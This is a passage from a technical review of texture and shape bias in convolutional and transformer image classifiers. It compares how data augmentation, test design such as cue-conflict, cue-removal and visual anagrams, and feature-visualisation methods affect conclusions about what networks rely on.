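| Cutout | 12.3% | 45.2% | 21.4% | 76.9% | 20.3% |
| Sobel filtering | 12.8% | 38.9% | 24.8% | 71.2% | 25.1% |
| Gaussian blur | 14.1% | 41.7% | 25.2% | 75.8% | 29.6% |
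| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% | 33.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 75.6% | 42.2% |

Blur and noise damage fine detail, which carries much of the texture, while large outlines survive. Colour distortion makes colour a less reliable cue, and style transfer copies colours along with surface patterns. Hermann and colleagues were motivated by the broader idea that people see objects in much more varied lighting than ImageNet contains, and that this variety may help them learn shapes.

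The increase in shape bias with Sobel filtering is the least convincing. Shape answers rose by only 1.1 percentage points, so about two thirds of the increase comes from lost texture answers, compared with about a third for noise. With centre crops, Sobel filtering had no effect on shape bias and lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 52.4%.

Cutout and rotation lowered shape bias when combined with centre crops. The square that cutout erases can interrupt an outline, as a crop does, while the same texture remains visible elsewhere. Rotation may have a similar effect because it changes the outline of a standing dog more than the look of its fur.

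Small differences in these tables may not mean much. Hermann and colleagues trained three ResNet-50s with centre crops under slightly different settings, and their shape biases were 28.4%, 25.2% and 25.9%. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which tested shape against colour instead of texture, found that the preference varied widely with the random starting weights.

Combining the augmentations had a much larger effect. Each row below keeps all the changes from the rows above it. The third column is accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the ImageNet categories.

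| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + augmenting 75% of images instead of 50% | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

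Milder cropping produced the largest single step, 12.6 points. Over the whole series, shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3% of all images, and texture answers fell from 48.4% to 23.3%. The share of images classified by either cue hardly changed, so the network switched from texture answers to shape answers.

The effects of colour distortion, blur and noise are only roughly additive, although Hermann and colleagues call them additive. Separately, the three raised shape bias by 6.3, 5.7 and 11.2 points, a total of 23.2, but together they raised it by only 16.6. One of the reported results may also be wrong, because the shape answers, texture answers and shape bias for noise alone are identical to those for colour distortion plus blur. The separate experiment with centre crops still supports the finding that noise has the largest effect of any single augmentation.

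A higher shape bias didn't always mean better shape recognition. Adding blur raised shape bias from 30.7% to 62.2%, but it raised accuracy on sketches by only 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on photographs by 5.7. Colour distortion accounted for most of the improvement on sketches.

Photographic negatives can also be used to test for shape, since they keep every outline but change the colours. *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) found that networks with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs could differ greatly on negatives. Batch normalisation, together with suitable augmentation or initialisation, helped them generalise. A negative swaps the light and dark sides of every edge, but the second layer's shift-tolerant edge detectors already respond the same way to both versions.

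### Is texture easier to learn?

Convolutional networks might prefer texture because they learn it more easily than shape. To test this, Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture conflicted, using one or the other as the label. One of their three datasets had large letters made of small ones, such as an H made of many copies of S. The two tasks in this dataset involve the same patterns at different scales, so neither has a built-in advantage.

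Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with less data and less training. A network restricted to patches of 17 by 17 pixels learned the small letters better, which suggests that recognising the large ones requires information from across the image. The networks also learned to classify by shape on the other two datasets, but nobody knows how much shape and texture information those images contain, so the comparison is less exact.

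Replacing convolution with local attention, which weights nearby positions by their content, gave a shape bias of 20.2%, close to the 23.2% of a comparable ResNet-50. The preference for texture therefore seems to come mainly from ImageNet and how networks are trained on it.

The training task had some effect on shape bias, but part of that effect came from augmentation. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* predicts that contrastive learning encourages the use of shape, because it trains a network to match copies of an image that differ in texture, for instance through blur. A ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training with labels. But training with labels and SimCLR's augmentations gave 40.4%, so contrastive learning wasn't necessary for the increase. A network can also contain shape information that doesn't determine its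 answers. For example, a linear classifier identified the shape from AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 77.9% accuracy.

### Edge maps over shuffled patches

Noise and blur weaken texture without giving the network a direct reason to learn outlines. Tripathi, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Edges to Shapes to Concepts*, designed an augmentation that does both. The software reduces one photograph to an edge map s, using a filter much like Sobel's. It cuts another photograph into patches and shuffles them, giving an image t with local texture but no overall shape. It then mixes the two:

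$$x=\lambda t+(1-\lambda)s$$

The label comes from the edge map. The random weight λ averages 0.8, so the edge map typically appears at a fifth of its original contrast. The shuffled patches also contain edges, and the network has to tell these apart from the ones that form an object. Half the images in each training batch are ordinary photographs, which helps preserve normal accuracy.

| Network | Shape bias, ordinary → augmented | Accuracy on edge drawings | Accuracy on ImageNet |
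|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19.8% → 23.5% | 13.8% → 35.6% | 76.4% → 77.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7% → 27.9% | 20.6% → 41.9% | 78.6% → 79.0% |
| ViT-B | 33.1% → 37.9% | 13.8% → 41.3% | 79.5% → 85.5% |
| ViT-L | 47.0% → 48.1% | 55.6% → 75.0% | 85.8% → 86.2% |

Accuracy on edge drawings improved far more than shape bias. Some of the improvement on edge drawings is unsurprising, because the training images contained edge maps. A network can evidently learn to use outlines when they are the only useful cue and still often rely on texture when it is available. On silhouettes, which have outlines but no internal edges, the ResNet-50 didn't improve at all.

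Tripathi and colleagues argue that the cue-conflict test favours networks trained on stylised images. In their comparison, a method that trains on such images gave the larger ResNets a slightly higher shape bias, but edge maps gave better results on edge drawings. So two augmentations can rank differently on different tests of shape.

### Stylised training for segmentation

In semantic segmentation, a network labels every pixel, for example as road, car or sky. In *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025) divided street photographs into irregular regions and repainted each region in the style of a different painting. They trained two networks from scratch, the convolutional DeepLabV3+ and the transformer SegFormer.

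Instead of conflicting cues, their test uses two altered sets of images. One smooths away texture but preserves object boundaries, and the other shuffles patches so that texture remains without the overall shapes. If $Q_S$ and $Q_T$ are a network's scores on the two sets, its shape score is

$$\frac{Q_S/S}{Q_S/S+Q_T/T}$$

The constants S and T, here 25.99 and 36.43, are average scores over many networks and adjust for the difficulty of each set. Each Q measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, from 0 to 100. After ordinary training, DeepLabV3+ scored 19.9 without texture and 29.8 without shape, which gives 0.48. After training with 16 styles per image, it scored 41.4 and 15.9, which gives 0.79. The network got better at using shape and worse at using texture.

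The best number of styles depended on the architecture. On unaltered photographs, ordinary training gave DeepLabV3+ a score of 74.4 and SegFormer 67.8.

| Training images | DeepLabV3+, shape score | DeepLabV3+, unaltered photographs | SegFormer, shape score | SegFormer, unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.48 | 74.4 | 0.65 | 67.8 |
| One style per image | 0.77 | 59.9 | 0.81 | 59.2 |
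| 16 styles per image | 0.79 | 63.4 | 0.78 | 56.7 |

More styles helped the convolutional network on both measures but hurt the transformer on both. Repainting only about half of the 16 regions was a compromise for DeepLabV3+, giving a shape score of 0.66 and a score of 71.1 on unaltered photographs. On a more varied set of indoor and outdoor photographs, where texture is more informative, extra styles instead lowered DeepLabV3+'s shape score, though the score stayed higher than with ordinary training.

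*Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (Stillger, Hamscher and colleagues, 2026) used similar augmentations to train networks on computer-generated scenes and tested them on real near-infrared images. Full stylisation raised the shape scores of all three architectures for images of car interiors, but the results for street scenes were less consistent. In the last two rows, a generative model first gave the training images a near-infrared look, and the percentage is the chance of repainting each region.

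| Training images | DeepLabV3+ | SegFormer | Mask2Former |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated | 0.430 | 0.301 | 0.601 |
| One style per image | 0.437 | 0.516 | 0.684 |
| Infrared look, four regions, 75% | 0.477 | 0.577 | 0.529 |
| Infrared look, eight regions, 25% | 0.388 | 0.487 | 0.564 |

The same augmentation could raise the shape score of SegFormer and lower that of Mask2Former, another transformer-based network. A lower shape score didn't necessarily mean worse performance. The training in the last row lowered DeepLabV3+'s shape score but gave the network its best result on real street scenes, 50.4 compared with 21.6 for training on computer-generated images alone. Stillger and colleagues suggest that giving training images an infrared look helps DeepLabV3+ learn textures that transfer to real images, in which case relying more on texture is an improvement.

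### How much of this happens in the filters?

These experiments measured how the networks' predictions changed, and few examined the filters. Tripathi and colleagues counted how many dimensions of a network's image representation encode shape, and found that the share rose from 17.0% to 19.5% in ResNet-50. But each dimension depends on many layers of filters, so the count doesn't show which filters changed.

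Some of the filter studies fit the results on shape bias. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues found that strong noise removed high-frequency filters from the first layer but Cutout didn't, and Hermann and colleagues found that noise raised shape bias much more than Cutout did. However, the two groups studied different networks, and the filters came from networks trained on CIFAR-10. Jang and Tong found coarser filters and more reliance on shape in the same networks, but training with blur changed every layer at once, so the coarser filters may not have caused the greater reliance on shape.

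A preference for shape is different from having coarse filters, because even a large outline can need fine filters to detect it. The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a high shape bias and did better than an ordinary one on almost every distortion, but it did worse on blurred images. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that it relied on sharp edges, and that the paintings had added a lot of high-frequency detail to its training images.

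The effect of the learning rate also doesn't fit a simple link between fine filters and texture bias. Hermann and colleagues found that higher learning rates increased a ResNet-50's shape bias. In Chowers and Weiss's linear theory, a higher learning rate makes the first layer more sensitive to fine detail, which should favour texture if fine filters mainly detect texture. This is only a weak test, because ResNets use batch normalisation and the learning rate fell during training.

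A more direct approach would be to disable particular filters and measure whether shape bias changes. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* proposed a similar experiment in 2017, but the augmentation studies described here don't report one.

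## Do tests of texture bias measure what a model relies on?

Most of the shape-bias figures for augmentation come from one set of 1,280 cue-conflict images. If those images exaggerate how much networks depend on texture, the conclusions about cropping, noise and blur need rechecking.

### Objections to the images

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert and colleagues object that style transfer copies colours and pieces of contour as well as texture, so a boat repainted in the style of a chair can contain parts of a chair's outline. The repainting also covers the background. In an image of an aeroplane with the texture of a clock, the texture fills the whole picture while the aeroplane's outline appears only once. Convolutional networks combine responses from every position, which gives the texture more influence. The people in the original experiment answered by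 clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the categories, which may have steered them towards shape when they were unsure.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested the objection about backgrounds in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They measured the shape bias of 86 models on cue-conflict images before and after masking out the texture around each object. Masking consistently raised shape bias without any retraining, by about as much as stylised training raises it on unmasked images. A blank background also makes an outline easier to see, so masking probably strengthened the shape cue as well as weakening the texture cue.

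Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. Participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. People in the original experiment may therefore have strongly preferred shape partly because they couldn't identify some of the textures.

Measured shape bias also depends on how answers are scored. The usual procedure considers only the 16 categories in the test, even if a network's first choice is one of ImageNet's many other labels. Under this rule, the networks that Kim and colleagues tested matched the shape on 20% of the images and the texture on 30%, on average. When the first choice among all labels was scored instead, the averages were 4% and 21%. A shape bias calculated from these averages would be 40% under the first rule and 16% under the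 second, a bigger difference than most single augmentations made.

### Preference and reliance

Even with perfect images, a cue-conflict test measures only which cue a model prefers when two cues disagree. Reliance is how much accuracy the model loses when a cue is removed, and a model can prefer a cue without relying on it.

Suppose a network gives each class 3 points if its texture matches the image and 2 if its outline matches, then picks the class with the most points. For an image of a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2, so the network always classifies such images by texture and has a shape bias of 0%. But if we remove the texture from an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" still gets 2 points and the other classes get none, so the network loses no accuracy.

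In real photographs, backgrounds and accidental resemblances also add points to the wrong classes. If a wrong class gets 2.5 points, removing the cat's texture causes an error but removing its outline doesn't. What the network relies on therefore depends on the photographs as well as on the network itself.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance using 800 photographs, 50 in each of 16 everyday categories. They removed global shape by cutting each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the patches. They removed local shape with a 6-by-6 grid, which has patches about 37 pixels wide, and colour by converting to greyscale.

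They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel mainly with nearby pixels of similar colour. Pixels across a strong edge differ too much in colour to have much influence, so the filter smooths fur or brickwork but largely preserves outlines.

Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern. They chose from written category names, which avoids the problem with the icons. The table shows what share of their accuracy on the original photographs people and networks kept on the other versions.

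| | Without texture | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 92.5% | 94.9% | 64.7% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 89.2% | 87.0% | 24.0% | 98.7% |
| CLIP | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 98.4% |

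The ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% without global shape, but only 28% without local shape. People also lost the most accuracy without local shape, but they kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks aren't inherently biased towards texture, and that ordinary training makes them depend heavily on local shape.

A modern training recipe raised the ResNet-50's figure without local shape from 28% to 62%, so the architecture isn't the main cause of the weakness. The comparison doesn't show which change helped, because the recipe trains for 600 passes through the images instead of 100, uses a different optimiser and loss, and adds several augmentations.

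The published training settings suggest one possible explanation: CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and mixes their labels. Of the eight convolutional networks in the study, the four with CutMix in their listed recipes kept 44% to 65% of their accuracy when local shape was removed, compared with 22% to 42% for the other four. CutMix could teach a network to recognise objects from fragments, or it could make straight seams familiar. The eight networks also differ in many other ways, so this pattern is only weak evidence that CutMix explains the difference.

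### How well does the test remove each cue?

The bilateral filter left an average of 52% of the texture, which Burgert and colleagues measured by local variance and high-frequency energy. It also reduced their measure of shape to 80% of its original value. A Gaussian blur left only 35% of the texture but reduced shape to 66%. The ordinary ResNet-50 might have kept less than 80% of its accuracy if the filter had removed all the texture. But smoothed photographs look unlike anything in its training data, which could lower its accuracy for reasons unrelated to texture.

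Shuffling patches creates false edges where unrelated patches meet. Shuffled images had a texture score of 1.000, but the formula caps the score at 1, so it can't measure any detail that shuffling adds.

Burgert and colleagues estimated the effect of the seams by copying two-pixel-wide strips along the patch borders of a shuffled photograph onto the unshuffled original. The table gives the share of its accuracy that each of three networks kept.

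| Network | 4-by-4 grid, lines only | 4-by-4 grid, shuffled | 8-by-8 grid, lines only | 8-by-8 grid, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 81% | 55% | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 84% | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 96% | 86% | 91% | 35% |

With the 8-by-8 grid, the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 46 percentage points from the lines alone, half of what it lost when the patches were shuffled. This drop may overstate the effect of the seams, because a strip laid over an intact photograph creates up to three new edges, one on each side and one down the middle, whereas shuffling creates only one. The strips also interrupt real contours.

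The control supports the finding that shuffling lowers accuracy more than the seams it creates, but exactly how much accuracy is lost to missing local shape remains uncertain. The control also suggests that modern training did more than make the ResNet-50 robust to seams. On the 8-by-8 grid, the lines hurt both versions about equally, but the modern one kept far more accuracy when the patches were shuffled.

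The choice of photographs also favoured the networks. Burgert and colleagues mostly used the photographs that a pretrained ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, adding some by hand for aeroplanes, knives and ovens. Photographs with several strong cues probably produce high confidence, and losing one of those cues does less harm. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept an average of only 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Removing texture may have done more harm here than on the selected photographs partly because the categories are finer, since telling two breeds of dog apart can depend on their coats.

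The ranking of the two cues is more stable than the percentages. Removing local shape did more harm than removing texture in 88% of the ImageNet classes. Understandably, classes such as zebra, corn and stone wall depended unusually little on local shape. The percentages depend on how the researchers counted answers. They accepted a network's answer only if its probability was above 50%. Accepting the most probable category instead raised the ordinary ResNet-50's figure without local shape from 28% to 36%.

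### Is local shape a kind of texture?

Burgert and colleagues count the outline of an ear or a wheel as local shape, and repeated patterns and fine surface detail as texture. A 37-pixel patch of a cat photograph can contain plenty of fur but only part of an ear, so shuffling such patches breaks up the ear and leaves most of the fur intact. On this definition, the network therefore depends more on shape.

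On a broader definition, texture includes any collection of local patterns whose overall arrangement doesn't matter, so a jumble of eyes, ears and fur would count as cat texture. Style transfer copies something close to texture in this sense, which is why pieces of contour appear in cue-conflict images. The two studies may therefore describe much the same behaviour: the network relies on patterns larger than a tuft of fur and smaller than a whole cat. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the original cue-conflict result may have reflected a reliance on local shape.

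Small patches contain enough information to classify many photographs. Doshi and colleagues report that BagNet-33, a network whose units each receive input from at most 33 by 33 pixels, labels 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The ordinary ResNet-50's poor results on shuffled 37-pixel patches therefore reflect the information it has learned to use, which can be less than the patches contain.

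### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

Networks also rely on different cues for different kinds of image. Burgert and colleagues ran the same tests on ResNet-50s for five sets of everyday photographs, five of medical images and five of satellite and aerial images. On everyday photographs, shuffling patches hurt performance most, while removing texture or colour hurt it little. When they removed two cues at once from these photographs, the networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

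Medical networks depended more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which are greyscale. Removing texture lowered accuracy moderately on tissue samples and blood cells but only a little on skin lesions and retinas. Satellite networks lost a lot of accuracy without texture and a noticeable amount without colour. Shuffling reduced their accuracy less than it did for the photograph networks. These results are plausible because a field or a residential area has a characteristic surface pattern but no fixed outline.

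Some of the difference comes from pretraining. In the main comparison, the networks for the smaller photograph sets were pretrained on ImageNet, while the medical and satellite networks started from random weights. Photograph networks that started from random weights were more sensitive to the loss of texture and colour than the pretrained ones. ImageNet pretraining reduced the satellite networks' performance losses from removing these cues by up to 20%.

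The size of objects in the image could also contribute. A filter about 12 pixels wide smooths the fur on a dog that fills the picture, but it might blur a whole car or small building seen from above. The test may therefore count the shapes of some small objects in satellite images as texture.

In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) took a pretrained ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, and spread out the positions that its max-pooling step compares, so that the step combines information from a wider area. They left the network's filters unchanged and trained only the final classification layer on each of six small datasets.

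Accuracy rose from 84.7% to 86.4% on traffic signs and from 92.9% to 93.4% on silhouettes, but fell from 71.5% to 58.7% on dog breeds. Sawada and colleagues interpret this as a shift from texture to shape. But accuracy also fell slightly on sketches, from 54.5% to 53.6%, when greater use of shape should have raised it. The later filters had learned to work with the original pooling, so some of the losses may have come from changing the pooling without retraining those filters. Either way, networks with identical filters can differ greatly in how well they use a cue.

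### Separate pictures of shape and texture

Kim and colleagues replaced cue-conflict images with separate pictures for each cue. For shape, they blurred an object's interior and then drew its contours in white on black. For texture, they cut patches from inside an object and rearranged them. They used ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses and iPods, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries and cheetahs. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

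Their measure, sensitivity, depends on where the correct label comes in a network's ranking of all its labels:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1{r_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the rank of the correct label for image i, and N is the number of images. If the correct label comes first, second and hundredth on three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. Shape preference is the sensitivity to shape divided by the sum of the sensitivities to shape and texture.

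Scoring shape and texture separately matters most for adversarial training. In a comparison of 32 ResNet-50s, adversarial training raised shape preference on cue-conflict images more than methods designed to encourage the use of shape did. On the new images, it had no clear effect on preference and didn't increase sensitivity to shape or texture. The higher shape bias of adversarially trained networks on cue-conflict images therefore isn't good evidence that they recognise shapes better.

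Mixed augmentation, which combines two photographs or masks part of one, had a more useful effect. The eight networks trained this way became more sensitive to both shape and texture, and their preference shifted towards shape, though some of them were also trained on images with distorted textures. Across all 32 networks, those more sensitive to either cue tended to be more accurate on ordinary photographs.

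This test also has weaknesses. It measures shape on hourglasses and texture on strawberries, so a difference between the two scores can reflect the categories as well as the cues. When Kim and colleagues included less distinctive categories, the preference results became mixed and statistically insignificant, even for training methods that strongly encourage networks to use shape. In addition, the shape pictures are contour drawings, so the test favours networks that handle drawings well.

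Kim and colleagues also validated the test partly by checking that it gave the results they expected. For example, they expected adversarial training to favour neither cue, because it changes images almost invisibly. But Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to fine detail, so a shift away from texture would also have been plausible.

### Visual anagrams

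A distinctive piece of a contour may be enough to recognise the whole. Doshi and colleagues designed a test in which the arrangement of the parts is the only useful cue. They used an image generator to make sixteen square patches that form one animal in one order and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Both pictures contain the same patches, so a network that only checks which patches are present can't get both right.

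The test has 72 pairs and nine kinds of animal. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals, so random guessing scores 1/81, or 1.2%. A ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. A vision transformer trained with labels scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, a model of the same size trained on captioned images, scored 77.8%. The two transformers had similar ImageNet accuracy, 76.4% and 75.0%. BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, which suggests that the seams between patches don't reveal the answers.

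Stylised training and adversarial training both raised shape bias substantially but had little or no effect on the anagram score. A network can therefore learn to ignore misleading textures without becoming much better at recognising how parts fit together. Across all 86 models, robustness to noise correlated more closely with the anagram score (0.81) than with shape bias (0.62).

The set is small, so each pair counts for 1.4 percentage points. All the pictures are computer-generated paintings of animals, so some models may do badly because the style is unfamiliar. To compare models with humans, Doshi and colleagues had people choose answers from icons much like the ones critics objected to in the original cue-conflict experiment.

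### Texture in real photographs

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, argue that texture strongly affects how networks classify real photographs. They first recorded how ImageNet networks classified 362,880 computer-generated pictures of 56 kinds of texture. A ResNet-50 labelled more than 25,000 of these pictures as objects with over 96% confidence. Texture alone can therefore produce a confident answer, but this doesn't show that networks need texture to classify photographs.

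They then assigned a texture to each ImageNet photograph and found the most common texture for each class. Networks were up to 67 percentage points more accurate on photographs with the usual texture for their class than on the others. Hoak and colleagues also examined "natural adversarial examples", unaltered photographs that networks confidently misclassify. More than 90% of them had a texture other than the usual one for their correct label.

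These results are much weaker than they look, because the method identifies textures from the network's own answers. It compares the probabilities the network gives for a photograph with those it typically gives for each kind of texture, and picks the closest match. Suppose the network usually labels pictures of stripes as "zebra" and pictures of grids as "window screen". A zebra photograph that it classifies correctly will tend to count as striped. If it mistakes the same photograph for a window screen, the photograph will tend to count as a grid, whatever the animal looks like.

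Misclassified photographs would therefore tend to have the "wrong" texture even if the network had classified every photograph by its outline. This especially affects the natural adversarial examples, because their collectors chose them for being misclassified.

In a partial check of the method, ten graduate students were given a photograph and four textures, and they chose the same texture as the method in 61% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. The method picks up some visible texture, but its choices differ from people's too often to support the size of the reported gaps. Researchers could instead have people label the textures without seeing the network's answers, then recalculate the accuracy gap.

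### Which claims about augmentation hold up?

The evidence is most consistent for combining several strong augmentations. Kim and colleagues found that mixed augmentation increased sensitivity to both shape and texture. Burgert and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained with the modern recipe, which includes such augmentation, depended less on every cue they removed. Longer training and other changes to the recipe could account for part of that reduction.

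There is less evidence that training on noise and other distortions of texture shifts networks towards shape. Five networks trained this way shifted towards shape on Kim and colleagues' images (p = 0.010), which agrees with Hermann and colleagues' result for noise. But when Kim and colleagues applied the cue-removal test to the same networks, they found no clear change (p = 0.82).

Even the direction of stylised training's effect depends on the test. Stylised training greatly raises shape bias on cue-conflict images. A group of three networks trained on images with conflicting cues, including stylised ones, also shifted towards shape on the contour and texture pictures, but the same group shifted towards texture in the cue-removal test. Stylised training hardly changed anagram scores. It is reasonably well supported that stylised training makes networks better at ignoring misleading texture,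 but not that it teaches them to recognise whole shapes.

None of these newer studies varied how the training images were cropped, so the claim that random crops favour texture still depends on the original cue-conflict images. The flaws in those images affected networks trained with random crops and with centre crops, so the direction of the difference may be right even if the percentages are wrong.

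## What does a picture of a learned feature show?

Cue-conflict and cue-removal tests measure a network's answers. Much of the other evidence on preprocessing consists of pictures of what networks learned, which show, for example, edge filters after Sobel filtering or a lack of fine filters after training with strong noise. People often conclude from such a picture that a network "looks for edges", which can mean at least four things. The picture is much better evidence for some of these than for others.

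### Four claims

If a picture of one filter in an animal classifier shows stripes, the safest claim is that the filter has a striped pattern. In the first layer, the weights are enough to confirm this, as long as any linear preprocessing is counted as part of the filter. In later layers, the weights apply to other units' responses instead of to pixels, so even describing the pattern takes some analysis.

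A second claim is that a unit responds to stripes. That response also depends on the unit's bias, which can eliminate it when the stripes are faint, and on any normalisation. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) describes a PyTorch copy of InceptionV1 whose local response normalisation differed slightly from the original's. This step divides each response by a measure of other units' responses at the same position. The differences significantly changed the model's behaviour, and no picture of a first-layer filter would have revealed them. Evidence for the claim comes from recording the unit's responses to many images, with and without stripes, at several contrasts.

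Someone may also mean that the network's answer depends on stripes. Testing this requires an intervention, such as removing the stripes from zebra photographs or disabling the unit, and checking whether the label changes. A network's filters and its answers can each change without much change in the other. Deep networks with frozen random first-layer filters were about as accurate as networks with trained ones, and one ResNet50's accuracy on faded photographs rose from 7% to 71% while its weights hardly changed.

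"The network perceives stripes" is the hardest claim to define. Vision researchers can test whether a person perceives a faint grating by checking whether they reliably distinguish images with the grating from images without it. The same test works for a network and requires no assumptions about experience. The network has to pass at different contrasts, positions and brightness levels, so that a side effect such as average brightness can't explain its success.

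The criterion must also specify which output counts, which could be the network's own label or the answer of a classifier attached to its internal responses. Studies of contrast sensitivity reached different conclusions about networks partly because they used different outputs. A network could meet the criterion with an attached classifier and still label every zebra by the savannah behind it, so perceiving stripes in this sense doesn't mean relying on them to choose a label.

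### How feature visualisation works

Feature visualisation computes an image that excites a chosen unit as strongly as possible. The software starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the image x in the direction that raises the unit's response f(x):

$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

Activation maximization changes an image's pixels while keeping the network's weights fixed. According to *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), this searches for a local maximum of the activation, and the researcher has to choose the step size η and the number of steps.

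For the filter [-1, +1], every optimisation step darkens the left pixel and lightens the right one until they reach 0 and 255. The bias doesn't affect this result, provided the software maximises the unit's value before negative values are set to zero. A unit with a bias of -30 needs a difference of at least 31 grey levels to respond, and a unit with a bias of -200 needs at least 201, yet both have the same picture. A visualisation therefore can't show how much contrast a unit needs, which training on faded images could change.

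In a deep network, this plain version produces mostly noise. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes images full of meaningless high-frequency patterns that strongly excite the unit. It traces part of the problem to pooling and to filters that move several pixels at a time, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. The paper's remedies closely resemble the preprocessing and augmentation used in training.

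The first is a change of coordinates. Instead of adjusting pixels, the software adjusts a number $z_k$ for each spatial frequency k and multiplies it by a scale $s_k$ to get that frequency's strength in the image, $\hat x_k$. By the chain rule, a step then changes the image by

$$\Delta\hat x_k=\eta\,s_k^2\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \hat x_k}$$

The scales follow the average spectrum of photographs, in which amplitude falls roughly as 1/f. A grating that repeats every 20 pixels has a fifth of the frequency of one that repeats every 4, so its amplitude changes 25 times as much for the same gradient. The coarser grating therefore dominates the picture even if the unit responds equally to both.

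Olah and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which evens out step sizes here as it does in training. This lowers the ratio from 25 to about 5, but it also makes the picture depend much less on which frequencies the unit responds to most strongly. If the gradients stay steady, every $z_k$ grows at about the same rate, so the picture ends up with roughly the spectrum of a photograph whatever those frequencies are.

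The software treats colour similarly. It measures how red, green and blue vary together in the training images, then adjusts uncorrelated mixtures of them. If red and green have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, plain gradient ascent on these mixtures changes the shared brightness of red and green 19 times as much as the contrast between them when both have the same gradient.

At each of 2,560 steps, the software also randomly transforms the image before measuring the response. It shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, resizes it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. A 5-degree rotation moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by almost 9 pixels, so a fine pattern that produces a strong response only when it lines up exactly with the network's pooling grid no longer produces one.

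None of this changes the network. The change of coordinates affects which local maxima the software reaches and how quickly, but not which images are local maxima. Olah and colleagues report that it gives quite different pictures that look much better, though they say a fair comparison is difficult. They couldn't tell whether it only speeds up the search or also leads it to a different result.

In a comparison of preprocessing methods, smooth, coarse pictures of features are weak evidence that a network prefers coarse detail. The visualisation settings have to be the same for both networks, and even then they can hide a difference in frequency preference that tests with gratings would reveal.

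### Same network, different pictures

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, compared visualisation methods on the same trained networks. They made pictures for ImageNet classes, then checked whether the network itself, and separately CLIP, gave each picture the intended label. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Method | Labelled correctly by ResNet-50 | Labelled correctly by CLIP |
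|---|---|---|
| Scaled Fourier coordinates | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

The first row is for the method of Olah and colleagues. MACO fixes the strength of each frequency to that of a typical photograph and changes only the phases. With both methods, ResNet-50 usually gave a different label to a picture made to excite one of its class units. This can happen because the software raises one score without holding the others down. If the score for "goldfish" rises from 5 to 40 while the score for "tench" rises from 5 to 45, the network labels the picture "tench".

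VITAL adjusts the picture until responses in several layers have the same distribution as the responses to real photographs of the class, rather than maximising a response. Matching the late layers this way almost guarantees the right label, so the 99.9% is less impressive than it seems. The CLIP result is more independent evidence. In a study with 58 participants, people also described VITAL's pictures more accurately than those from the other methods.

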